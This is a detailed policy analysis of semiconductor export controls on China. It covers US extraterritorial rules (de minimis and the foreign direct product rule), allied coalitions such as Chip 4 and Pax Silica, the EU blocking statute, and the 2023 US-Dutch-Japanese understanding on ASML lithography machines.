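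For years the United States blocked chip sales to openly military customers in China but allowed sales of the same chips to commercial ones, and it learned that shell companies were passing them on. Opponents of a new regime reply that closing these gaps would require laws that The Hague and Tokyo have been reluctant to pass. Starting with a list and adding the rest later would avoid a parliamentary fight at the start, but it would allow several years of leakage.

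Voting raises the question of sovereignty most directly. If the members keep unanimity, the Netherlands can block any control on ASML, and the body becomes a smaller Wassenaar with fewer adversaries among its members. Majority voting would let Washington and Tokyo decide what the most valuable Dutch company may sell, which no Dutch government is likely to accept. A possible compromise would require consensus for the list and add a "no-undercut" rule, under which a member consults the government that refused a sale before approving the same one. The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological items, already has such a rule. It would make backfill slower and more embarrassing, though a determined government could still go ahead.

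Sharing more information would be the easiest improvement. Wassenaar members report approvals of sensitive exports only in aggregate, twice a year, giving the quantity and destination country without having to name the buyer. Officials in a chip regime could exchange the names of suspect buyers and details of pending applications within days, which would help a licensing officer in Tokyo spot a company that American investigators already knew. But firms would worry about who saw their sales data, and showing American officials every planned ASML sale would revive European suspicions from the CoCom years.

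Lind and Mastanduno raise the broadest objection, which is that the allies do not share enough fear of China. The 2024 controls partly counter this, since 14 countries aligned parts of their lists with Washington's. But they did so for items they lost little by controlling, and they kept full control over licences.

The United States may also lack the people to build a regime. Benson and Linafelter report that BIS has restricted travel to Wassenaar, cut back its staff's contacts with foreign governments and lost experienced officials who negotiated earlier agreements. These talks depend on technical details such as the precision of a machine's positioning system, so the United States would probably struggle to lead a permanent body on chip controls while withdrawing specialists from Wassenaar.

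### Chip 4 and the Japanese curbs on Korea

Governments can also cooperate on chips without committing to export controls. In 2022 the Biden administration proposed a group of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which the press called Chip 4. Its stated purpose was to make chip supply more secure by identifying where shortages might arise and how the four could warn and help each other. Senior officials held their first meeting by video in February 2023. The group never agreed on export controls.

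South Korea was the most hesitant of the four governments in the Chip 4 talks, because the likely harm was immediate and the benefits were vague. China and Hong Kong were buying about 60 per cent of its chip exports, and Samsung and SK Hynix depended on their Chinese plants. A formal group that included Taiwan would also involve Beijing's most sensitive political claim, that Taiwan is part of China. Korean officials feared that China would see Chip 4 as an alliance against it, whatever the agenda, so they took care to describe it as a forum for consultation.

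South Korea also had a recent reason to distrust Japan, one of its prospective partners. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for shipments to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals, on which Korean chip and display makers relied. It also moved to strike South Korea from its "white list" of trusted trading partners. Japan cited concerns about Korean export controls, but most Koreans saw the measures as punishment for their Supreme Court's rulings that Japanese companies must compensate people forced to work for them during the Second World War.

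The curbs did less harm than Seoul feared. World Bank research cited by Allen and Goldston found that Japanese firms moved production of the chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea, where the Japanese licence requirement did not apply. Japan had no rule like the American FDPR to extend the requirement to goods made abroad.

Still, a government asked to share supply chain information will want to know how its partners might use it. When Washington proposed Chip 4, South Korea had spent almost three years trying to reduce its dependence on Japanese materials. The two governments did not settle their dispute until 2023, when Japan lifted its export curbs in March and restored South Korea's trusted status in July.

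### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's main chip coalition is Pax Silica, launched in December 2025. The founding signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. They agreed to cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. A separate text on AI access and development, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35, but a country that signed it has not necessarily joined Pax Silica. The Netherlands was not a founder. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

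South Korea was a founding signatory of the new group, although it had been cautious about Chip 4. The new group was larger, Taiwan was not a founding signatory, and joining required no measure against China. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. That makes it easier to sign, so a long list of signatories is poor evidence of agreement on export controls.

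A second text, the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, is more directly relevant. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that it aims to strengthen efforts against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The signatories are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026). The group could help trace chips smuggled through trading hubs like Singapore and the Emirates, but it can do little about lithography without the Netherlands, which did not sign.

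Funding is also uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports plans for a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, with open questions about who will pay and who will monitor the work. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* urges Washington to offer its partners spending and firm commitments "rather than just one-way supplication". It gives the example of a mineral-processing plant in Canada or Australia that needs help to start operating.

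## How US law reaches equipment made abroad

The United States claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make and sell entirely outside its borders, so it does not always have to wait for an ally to adopt a control. BIS can, for example, require a licence for a machine shipped directly from the Netherlands to Shanghai. It does this under two extraterritorial rules. Under the de minimis rule, BIS considers how much controlled American content the product contains. Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), it considers whether American technology, software or equipment helped to make the product or, in some cases, a chip inside it.

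A product that either rule covers is "subject to" the American regulations but does not necessarily need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats these as separate questions in its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which defines the regulations' reach. BIS can therefore claim authority over a Dutch machine and still leave the licensing to the Dutch.

### Counting American content

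The de minimis calculation is a simple fraction:

controlled US share (%) = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished item × 100

American content is "controlled" if it would need a BIS licence to go to the same destination. A part must also be essential to the machine, normally included in its sale and shipped with it, according to the regulation's text as reprinted by CustomsMobile, a website on customs rules. American know-how used to design or build the machine does not count towards the total. The exporter calculates the total and must keep a record of how it arrived at the values.

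For most destinations, including China, American law applies to a foreign-made item only if its share of controlled American content is above 25 per cent. For embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba, the threshold is 10 per cent. Certain named items have no threshold, so any controlled American content is enough.

Suppose a Dutch company sells a machine for €60 million. It contains €20 million of American parts, of which €9 million would need a US licence for export to China. The controlled share is therefore 15 per cent, below the ordinary threshold of 25 per cent, so the company can ship the machine to China without a US licence. A sale of the same machine to Iran would fall under American law, because the threshold there is 10 per cent, or €6 million. If BIS set the threshold for this type of machine at zero, the sale to China would fall under American law as well.

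A company whose equipment is just above the 25 per cent threshold can avoid US controls by replacing a few American parts with European ones. With a zero threshold, it has to replace every controlled American part, which may be impossible if an important one has no substitute.

### The zero threshold for ASML's older scanners

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first used a zero threshold for lithography machines in its October 2023 equipment rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. The threshold applied to immersion DUV scanners with an overlay above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometres, including two of ASML's older models, the 1970i and 1980i. Overlay measures how accurately a scanner lines up each layer of the pattern with the one below. The Netherlands already required export licences for the more accurate models.

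The rule applied only if the scanner was going to a plant that would use it for advanced logic chips and the country of export had not put that type of scanner on its own control list. Japan had listed immersion scanners in July 2023, so Nikon was outside the rule from the start. The rule named no company, but ASML was in practice the only established maker it affected, because the Netherlands had not yet listed these models.

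*Slaying Self-Reliance*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the zero threshold as a way to force the Dutch to align with Washington. The rule's wording supports that reading, since the Dutch government could stop the American rule from applying by adopting its own control. It adopted one in September 2024, when it took over the licensing of these scanners. The American rule was still in the regulations in August 2026.

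### From Huawei's chips to foreign machines

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) can reach a product with no American content. For example, an American company may use its technology to build a deposition machine that a Taiwanese plant uses to make a chip. The chip contains no American parts, so its de minimis share is zero. But because the machine is the "direct product" of American technology and is essential to the plant's production, the chip falls under American law if the rule's other conditions are met.

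The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) has several versions. Each has a product test, which covers what the item is and how it was made, and a second test based on the destination, the buyer or the use. The second test generally depends on "knowledge", which includes having reason to know.

| Rule | Product test | Destination, buyer or use |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2020 | Items made with specified American technology, software or equipment | Any transaction involving Huawei or its listed affiliates |
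| Advanced computing, October 2022 | Chips above a performance threshold, and computers containing them, made with American technology or tools | China at first, later worldwide |
| Supercomputers, October 2022 | A wide range of items made with American technology or tools | Use in a supercomputer in China |
| Equipment, December 2024 | Specified advanced chipmaking machines made with American technology or tools, or containing a chip made with them | China and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau |
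| "Footnote 5", December 2024 | Most other chipmaking equipment and many parts, with a similar origin test | Sixteen listed Chinese organisations at first |

BIS issued the first Huawei rule in May 2020. It covered chips that Huawei had designed and that foreign plants made with American tools. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so BIS closed that gap in August. Triolo (2024), a technology policy analyst, describes the Huawei rule as the first major extraterritorial control of this kind. It affected TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which had all been supplying Huawei.

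The October 2022 rules extended the method from one company to much of China's advanced computing, but they mainly covered chips and computers. A Japanese etching machine shipped to an ordinary Chinese chip plant was still generally outside the FDPR, and also outside the de minimis rule unless it contained enough controlled American parts.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that Chinese companies were still buying foreign-made equipment that depended on American technology. On 2 December 2024, it responded with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which added two rules. The equipment rule covers a narrow group of advanced machines going to any buyer in China. The Footnote 5 rule covers a much broader range of equipment and parts, but only for particular buyers, which BIS marks with footnote 5 on the Entity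 List. According to Rhodium Group, the first sixteen buyers marked this way included subsidiaries of SMIC, plants connected to Huawei and a research centre working on lithography.

Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) extended the Footnote 5 rule to plants the bureau had not listed. The rule also applies when a seller knows that the equipment is going to a plant in China that makes advanced logic chips or DRAM. The extension does not cover plants that make only NAND.

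The most far-reaching change in December 2024 was to the product test, which under both new rules covers a machine that merely contains a chip made with American tools. Suppose the Dutch company in the earlier example removes every American part from its €60 million machine, but the machine's controller still uses a Taiwanese chip. If the Taiwanese plant made that chip with even one essential tool based on the specified American technology, the whole machine meets the product test. BIS says American tools are so common in chip plants that exporters should presume any chip was made with at least one. A seller has to rule this out before shipping the machine.

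Allen and Goldston of CSIS conclude that "effectively all chips on earth are considered U.S. origin". That fairly describes the rules' practical reach, but the legal test is how a chip was made, and meeting it does not change the chip's origin. BIS also added two zero de minimis thresholds to accompany the new FDPRs, and these apply only if the machine contains a U.S.-origin chip.

### Who is exempt, and why

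The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted 33 countries from the equipment rule in its December 2024 controls. Without the exemption, much of the world's trade with China in advanced chipmaking equipment would have needed American licences. The exempt countries, listed in *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, include Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Britain, Canada, Australia and most of the rest of Europe. An exporter in the Netherlands, for example, needs no American licence under the rule unless its parent company is based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Israel and Malaysia are not on the list.

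BIS explained that the exempt governments belong to multilateral control regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and have the legal authority to control important equipment. That may help explain why Taiwan, which is outside Wassenaar, is not exempt, but South Korea meets both conditions and is not exempt either.

The controls that governments had already adopted better explain which equipment-making countries received exemptions. Japan and the Netherlands already required licences for exports of advanced machines, and Washington was negotiating with them for further controls. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reported that both were expected to announce these in exchange for their exemptions. South Korea had not adopted comparable equipment controls. But some of the exemptions do not fit this explanation either. Rhodium Group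 points out that Germany received one despite having resisted alignment, and that the exemption was largely symbolic for allies with no equipment industry.

If a country not on the list, such as South Korea or Taiwan, adopted controls on the advanced machines equivalent to the American ones, its exporters would no longer need an American licence for those machines. Until South Korea does so, a Korean toolmaker has to apply to BIS before sending such a machine to China.

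The Footnote 5 rule restricts South Korea less than Taiwan. South Korea belongs to Country Group A:5, a set of friendly countries that US export law treats more leniently, and Taiwan does not. Under the rule as BIS wrote it in December 2024, a Korean company shipping from South Korea to a Footnote 5 buyer needed a licence for only one category of equipment, largely tools that can make both older and advanced chips, and only if South Korea had no equivalent control. A Taiwanese company shipping from Taiwan needed a licence for almost all the equipment the rule covered.

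Under the equipment rule, the exemption depends on where a machine is shipped from, so a Japanese company cannot use Japan's exemption for a machine it ships from a factory in Malaysia. Location also matters for American firms. Rhodium Group reports concerns that some had set up subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, run by people who were not American citizens or residents, to keep selling to advanced Chinese plants.

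### Reward and threat

An exemption lets a government decide for itself which of its companies' sales to allow. Those companies also avoid having to apply separately to US officials, who may be stricter and whose country's firms compete for the same customers. This gives South Korea and Singapore a reason to adopt American-style controls, and Japan and the Netherlands a reason not to relax theirs.

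The exemption is also a threat because it lifts the licence requirement while the United States keeps its claim to jurisdiction. BIS could end the Dutch exemption by removing the Netherlands from the list of exempt countries, and the Export Control Reform Act lets it do so without advance notice or public comment. Since January 2025, BIS has also had express power to notify individual companies that an FDPR covers their products and that they need a licence. Rhodium Group expected Germany to test the threat, since BIS could withdraw Germany's exemption if Berlin did not match the new American list.

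In May 2026 the list still had the same 33 countries, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*. Washington has reason to be cautious about removing any of them, because its services control covers only Americans. It needs allied governments to restrict what Dutch and Japanese engineers do in Chinese plants, and a government that had just lost its exemption would be less likely to help. The MATCH Act would make the threat more automatic by setting a zero threshold for machines from countries that missed its deadline.

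### The dispute over jurisdiction

International law generally expects a state to have a recognised connection with whatever it regulates. The least controversial connections are territory, which covers what happens within a state's borders, and nationality, which covers what its citizens and companies do abroad. Some states, led by the United States, also claim authority over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. Under the "protective principle", a state may act against a narrow class of foreign threats to its security or basic functions, such as espionage and counterfeiting of its currency.

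A Dutch company's sale of a Dutch-made machine to a Chinese buyer does not fit easily under any of these headings, so the American case rests largely on the origin of the technology. Its defenders argue that a country may attach conditions to technology it exports, and that foreign companies accept those conditions when they choose to use it. If the conditions lapsed once a foreign factory turned the technology into a new product, anyone could avoid American controls by manufacturing abroad. In December 2024 BIS argued that because the United States already restricted these machines when American companies made them, it should also restrict foreign versions that depended on American technology. Defenders can also invoke the protective principle on security grounds, since BIS links advanced chips to nuclear weapons design and autonomous weapons.

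Congress has given BIS broad authority under US law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Export Control Reform Act covers exports and re-exports of items under US jurisdiction "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". But a country cannot expand its rights under international law by passing a statute.

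Allies object that goods and technology, unlike people and companies, have no nationality. European governments argued this in 1982, when Reagan tried to stop European firms from supplying the Siberian gas pipeline, and the district court in The Hague agreed with them that September. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of a Texan group, had refused to deliver seismic equipment to a French buyer because of the American ban. The court found that none of the accepted grounds for jurisdiction justified applying the ban to a Dutch company, and ordered Sensor to deliver. No international court has ruled on the modern foreign direct product rule (FDPR).

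The argument from origin is strongest when a foreign company buys an important American component and agrees in the contract to restrictions on re-export. It is much weaker under the December 2024 test, because a toolmaker may have bought an ordinary chip from a distributor. That toolmaker would not have dealt with the American company whose machine helped make the chip, or had a chance to accept or refuse conditions. The protective principle would also need a very broad reading to justify the equipment rule. It could plausibly cover a sale to a weapons laboratory, but the rule covers sales to civilian plants in China because their products might eventually help the armed forces.

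Under American regulations, two countries' laws may apply to the same sale, and complying with one country's law does not excuse a company from complying with the other's. A company that needs a licence from BIS therefore cannot rely on a Dutch export licence instead.

### Why companies comply anyway

Foreign companies rarely test these arguments in court, because they have too much to lose. ASML depends on American suppliers and makes light sources for its scanners in San Diego. BIS could block the export of these parts under ordinary territorial jurisdiction, which no ally disputes. The United States can therefore threaten a company's supplies to enforce a claim over its sales, even though that claim would be much harder to defend on its own.

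In April 2018 BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had violated a settlement over illegal sales to Iran. Less than a month later, ZTE announced it had stopped its main operations. It recovered only after Washington agreed to a new settlement that included a $1 billion fine. To avoid that kind of risk, TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei, one of its largest customers, in September 2020.

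Software gives Washington similar leverage. Chip designers rely heavily on American programs, many of which need a digital key that the supplier renews periodically. BIS said in December 2024 that a key needs the same authorisation as the software or hardware it unlocks. If BIS imposes a new licence requirement on a product that a customer already owns, the supplier may need permission to renew the key.

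Penalties add to the pressure to comply. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university, and the Congressional Research Service puts its penalties at about $213 million. The Justice Department had also been investigating whether Applied Materials supplied SMIC through a South Korean subsidiary. Both companies are American, but a foreign toolmaker with offices, staff and customers in the United States is also exposed to enforcement there, so it may comply whether or not it accepts the American view of the law.

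### The EU blocking statute

In 1996 the European Union adopted a law meant for this kind of conflict, the blocking statute, after Congress passed sanctions that could penalise foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. Courts in the EU may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and companies can sue to recover losses the laws cause them. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its own interests or those of the EU.

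The EU's blocking statute applies only to the laws listed in its annex. The Commission updated the annex in 2018, after the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement, to cover sanctions on Iran, but did not add BIS's export regulations. It could propose adding them, but experience with Iran suggests this would accomplish little. Large European companies left Iran despite the statute, including the French oil company Total, which gave up a major gas project, because they feared losing access to American banks and customers more than they feared European penalties.

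A 2021 ruling by the EU's highest court showed how hard the EU's blocking statute is to apply. Telekom Deutschland had cancelled its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. The court held that the statute's ban on complying with the sanctions applied even if no American authority had ordered the company to act. But it also told the German courts to consider whether keeping the contracts would cause disproportionate losses to the company, whose parent earned about half of its revenue in the United States.

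Chipmaking equipment poses a further difficulty because the Dutch government itself restricts many of the same sales. The EU blocking statute would matter only for a machine that the Dutch government allowed ASML to sell and the US government did not. If the EU added BIS's rules to the statute's annex, ASML could then face a European penalty for refusing the sale and a US penalty for making it.

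## The 2023 understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan

The October 2022 rules generally left Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines outside American jurisdiction, so the Biden administration relied on persuading the two governments to restrict their own companies. Talks in Washington ended on 27 January 2023, and people familiar with them told reporters that the three countries had a deal. None of the governments has published the deal's terms.

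### What kind of agreement it was

In an informal understanding, governments tell each other what they intend to do, and each acts expecting the others to keep their word. Unlike a treaty, which usually needs a parliament's approval, an understanding creates no obligation under international law, so a government that feels cheated can complain or retaliate but has no legal claim. A regime such as the Wassenaar Arrangement may also lack legal force, but it has members, common lists and a procedure for changing them. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that some officials said "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because they still had details to settle.

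In public, both allies described their policies as national ones that happened to coincide. Yasutoshi Nishimura, Japan's trade minister, denied that Japan's new controls were coordinated with Washington, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China*. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, told the lower house of parliament in November 2022 that any new restriction would be a Dutch security decision and not a step towards the United States, as recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* (question time).

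Other official statements contradict this. On 31 January 2023, Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, told reporters, "We can't talk about the deal right now" (Alper and Shepardson, 2023, *US official acknowledges Japan, Netherlands deal to curb chipmaking exports to China*). That March, in her letter announcing the Dutch controls, Schreinemacher herself acknowledged that talks with unnamed "international partners" had also shown the need for them (Tweede Kamer, 2023, *Wapenexportbeleid*).

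### The campaign against an EUV licence

American pressure on the Netherlands began in 2018, after the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that the US Commerce Department first looked for a way to block the sale itself. Its audit found that the machine's American content was below the 25 per cent that would have brought it under US law.

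US officials then tried to persuade the Dutch government to block the sale. Defense Department officials met their Dutch counterparts at the Netherlands embassy in late 2018 and January 2019 to discuss the security risks. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, urged Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, to stop the sale when he visited The Hague in June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, officials gave him a classified intelligence report on what China might do with ASML's technology. ASML's licence to export the $150 million machine had expired unused on 30 June. Shortly after Rutte's visit, the Dutch government decided not to renew it, and the machine was never shipped to China.

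Schreinemacher later told parliament that the EUV restriction came from the Wassenaar list, not from a bilateral deal with Washington. The licence requirement did come from that list, but under Wassenaar each government decides whether to grant a licence, and the Dutch government had granted the EUV licence before the Americans objected.

The next American target was immersion DUV. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all adopt a presumption of denial for sales of EUV and immersion DUV machines to China. In June 2022, according to press reports, Graves asked Schreinemacher to stop DUV sales. When a member of parliament asked her whether this was true, she replied that the conversation was confidential (Dassen and Schreinemacher, 2022, *Vragen van het lid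 Dassen*).

### Acting first, then negotiating

The Biden administration restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 without waiting for the allies. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese chipmakers were buying machines as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, and because Washington wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it had refused to bear itself. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, called the rules "a down payment" and said that allies had kept asking for the United States to have "skin in the game".

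The US decision to restrict equipment sales to China without matching Dutch and Japanese controls was risky. American firms dominated several types of equipment so thoroughly that Dutch and Japanese companies had seen little point in competing. If those companies had the Chinese market to themselves, they might find it profitable to develop rival products, which they could later sell elsewhere too. CSIS judged that China would need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

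The talks then moved quickly. Biden raised chip exports with Japanese Prime Minister Fumio Kishida at a summit in Cambodia in November, and a senior American delegation visited The Hague and Brussels. Dutch members of parliament urged Schreinemacher to negotiate alongside the rest of the EU. She answered that export licensing was a national power, and that if the Netherlands made DUV technology part of a joint European position, the EU might bargain it away.

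By mid-December, newspapers were reporting an agreement in principle. Biden discussed immersion machines with Rutte at the White House in January, and Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, concluded the deal later that month. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported that the governments did not plan to announce it. Rutte had said earlier that day that if the talks produced a result, "it is questionable if this will be made very visible".

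### How analysts reconstructed the terms

A few weeks after the deal, before either ally had published any rules, CSIS tried to work out the deal's terms from what each country's companies made. The United States needed the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from selling replacements for the American machines, and to restrict the advanced lithography machines that no American firm could supply. People with knowledge of the deal confirmed to CSIS that it covered both points.

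It was harder to identify which lithography machines counted as advanced. The American rules of October 2022 aimed to stop Chinese-owned plants from making logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, which take EUV or immersion DUV machines to produce in quantity. The two older types of DUV machine, which work without water, were less suitable. A ban on them would also have been easier for China to work around, because a Chinese company, SMEE, marketed such machines, though its versions were far inferior.

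Dutch law supplied the last clue. The Wassenaar list covered lithography machines with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or with a "minimum resolvable feature" of 45 nanometres or less. The second figure comes from a formula:

minimum resolvable feature = wavelength × 0.35 ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. ASML's immersion machines have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, so the formula gives about 50 nanometres. That put them just outside the list, even though they can print finer patterns through repeated exposures. The Netherlands was already blocking EUV, so a deal had to go beyond Wassenaar to change anything, and immersion DUV was the obvious next step.

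The rules that followed confirmed CSIS's main conclusion. Japan put immersion machines on its list in July 2023, and the Netherlands added the most accurate ones in September. CSIS's other predictions were less accurate. It had expected the Dutch to rely on an EU provision on weapons of mass destruction, but Schreinemacher's letter cited the broader public security provision. CSIS also thought both allies would follow the United States in treating Chinese-owned plants more strictly than foreign-owned ones. But a Japanese official told Reuters, in *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China*, that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial and would allow exports whenever possible.

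National export rules are imperfect evidence of what the governments promised each other. Japan may have listed some machines for its own reasons, and the Netherlands may have promised restrictions that it applied through unpublished licensing decisions. The Dutch list of 2023 left out two older immersion models, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed authority over them that October. Its claim shows that Washington wanted the models controlled, but not whether the Dutch had agreed to control them.

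### The three lists compared

The table shows the lists as they stood in September 2023, before BIS revised its list. It draws on the Dutch order, which the Government of the Netherlands announced in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), and on the Japanese list, which appears in English in CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The last three rows deal with matters that the lists of machines do not cover.

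| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Not listed | Listed | Most accurate models only |
| Advanced deposition | Listed | Listed | Some types |
| Advanced etching | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Advanced cleaning and heat treatment | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Named Chinese chipmakers | Restricted | No equivalent | No equivalent |
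| Servicing by citizens in advanced Chinese plants | Restricted | No general control | No general control |
| Unlisted parts for advanced Chinese plants | Restricted | No general control | No general control |

Japan had the broadest new list, and the American list was short by comparison. The United States did not need to list an etching machine to stop its sale to an advanced Chinese plant, because its end-use control already applied there. Japan and the Netherlands had no equivalent control, so their companies could generally sell unlisted equipment to the same plant.

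The lists also differed in whether they singled out China. BIS's rules did so openly, while Japan's applied to every destination and the Dutch government called its policy "country-neutral". One Japanese official told Reuters that there was "an odd discomfort" with the American approach, because controlling the item was enough in the official's view.

### Why The Hague and Tokyo agreed

The Dutch and Japanese governments shared some of Washington's fears. Dutch intelligence services had named China the "biggest threat" to the country's technological position, according to OSW's *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023). The Dutch cabinet had also adopted a special policy for chip exports in December 2020, almost two years before the American rules. The policy aimed to prevent military or other undesirable uses, avoid strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership.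 Schreinemacher described it in a December 2022 letter (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2022).

But allies concerned about China did not necessarily share the American goal of keeping it as far behind as possible. Emily Kilcrease, a trade specialist at a Washington think tank, doubted that allies would adopt controls with that aim (Sevastopulo and Inagaki, 2022). The Dutch policy of 2020 had also been in force for two years without restricting any immersion machines.

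The evidence that intelligence briefings influenced Dutch export controls comes mainly from 2019. The Dutch government decided not to renew the expired EUV licence soon after Rutte received the American report, but it had also faced months of lobbying by then, so the report's effect cannot be separated from that of the lobbying. There is less evidence for 2023. The Dutch government said that it used its own intelligence services' assessments in licensing decisions, and it kept its exchanges with allies confidential.

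There is better evidence that American pressure influenced the Dutch decision. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a newsletter by a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, Dylan draws on interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials, who indicated that without that pressure the Netherlands would not have controlled immersion machines when it did. "The Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to," said one of the Americans. Another described the foreign direct product rule as a "pistol on the table", because Washington could have used it at any time to claim authority over ASML's sales.

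American officials have an interest in remembering their pressure as decisive, and their accounts do not establish that fear of US jurisdiction moved the Dutch. The same officials said they had held back from using the rule, chiefly because Biden valued alliances. Sullivan has said of allies that "you work with them rather than coerce them". Still, ASML depended on American suppliers, so the Dutch could see the danger without an explicit threat.

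There were commercial reasons both for and against an agreement. ASML stood to lose sales, and its chief executive, Peter Wennink, predicted that China would eventually develop the machines itself. He also complained that American companies had gained business in China after the Dutch blocked EUV, according to CEPA's *Dutch Dilemma*. The October rules partly addressed this complaint, because they restricted American toolmakers first. They also covered the deposition and etching machines that, in the Dutch view, had helped Chinese plants make up for the lack of EUV. An agreement among all three suppliers offered each some protection against losing customers to the others. Swanson (2023), in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*, reported that the Dutch and Japanese worried that foreign competitors would replace them in China and erode their technological edge.

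The effect of alliance ties is harder to separate from other influences. Rutte wrote in February 2023 that this would be "the century of democracy and thus the century of America", and American help for Ukraine had raised European confidence in Washington. Japan depends on the United States for its defence, and both countries' new security strategies called for closer coordination. These ties probably made the request hard to refuse, though they did not determine which machines to restrict.

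American pressure best explains when the Netherlands acted, while Dutch security policy and concern for ASML help explain why it accepted controls but kept them narrow. The evidence on Japan is too thin to rank the causes in the same way. Japanese officials shared American concerns about China's push for advanced technology, but some disliked Washington's confrontational approach and feared Chinese measures against Japanese exports such as electric cars.

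### The effects of secrecy

The allies kept the deal secret mainly because they feared Chinese retaliation. The Netherlands and China traded €73 billion of goods and services in 2021, according to Schreinemacher (2023). Newspapers reported the deal's existence within hours, but secrecy still let each ally present its rules as a national measure aimed at no particular country, and it left Beijing with no text to quote.

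China protested even though the three countries had not made their agreement public. Its ambassador in The Hague told a Dutch newspaper in March 2023, "This will not be without consequences." At the World Trade Organization, Chinese officials urged the three countries to give formal notice of their plans, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. Keeping the agreement private may have softened China's response, but there is no way to know how Beijing would have reacted to a public one.

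Dutch members of parliament had little public information about the talks. In November 2022 Alexander Hammelburg objected to learning about government policy from a newspaper interview. Schreinemacher then sent parliament a letter with a confidential annex, and officials gave closed briefings. After the press reported an agreement in December, Hammelburg and a colleague asked what the government had promised. The government replied on 20 December that policy changes were "not at issue" at that moment (Hammelburg, Sjoerdsma and colleagues, 2022, *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma*). The talks in Washington ended less than six weeks later. Members may have learned more in confidence, but they could not debate it in public.

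Schreinemacher's March letter announced controls on the "most advanced" immersion machines without naming a model. ASML took this to mean the NXT:2000i and its successors, according to the Internet Governance Project's *New Dutch semiconductor export controls, a global regime grows* (2023). The detailed order confirmed that reading almost four months later.

The most serious dispute was over how many restricted machines ASML could ship before the controls took full effect. The Dutch licence requirement began on 1 September 2023, but the government issued licences that let ASML keep delivering some restricted machines until January 2024. Dylan found that the American and Dutch governments had agreed this timetable in advance. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November.

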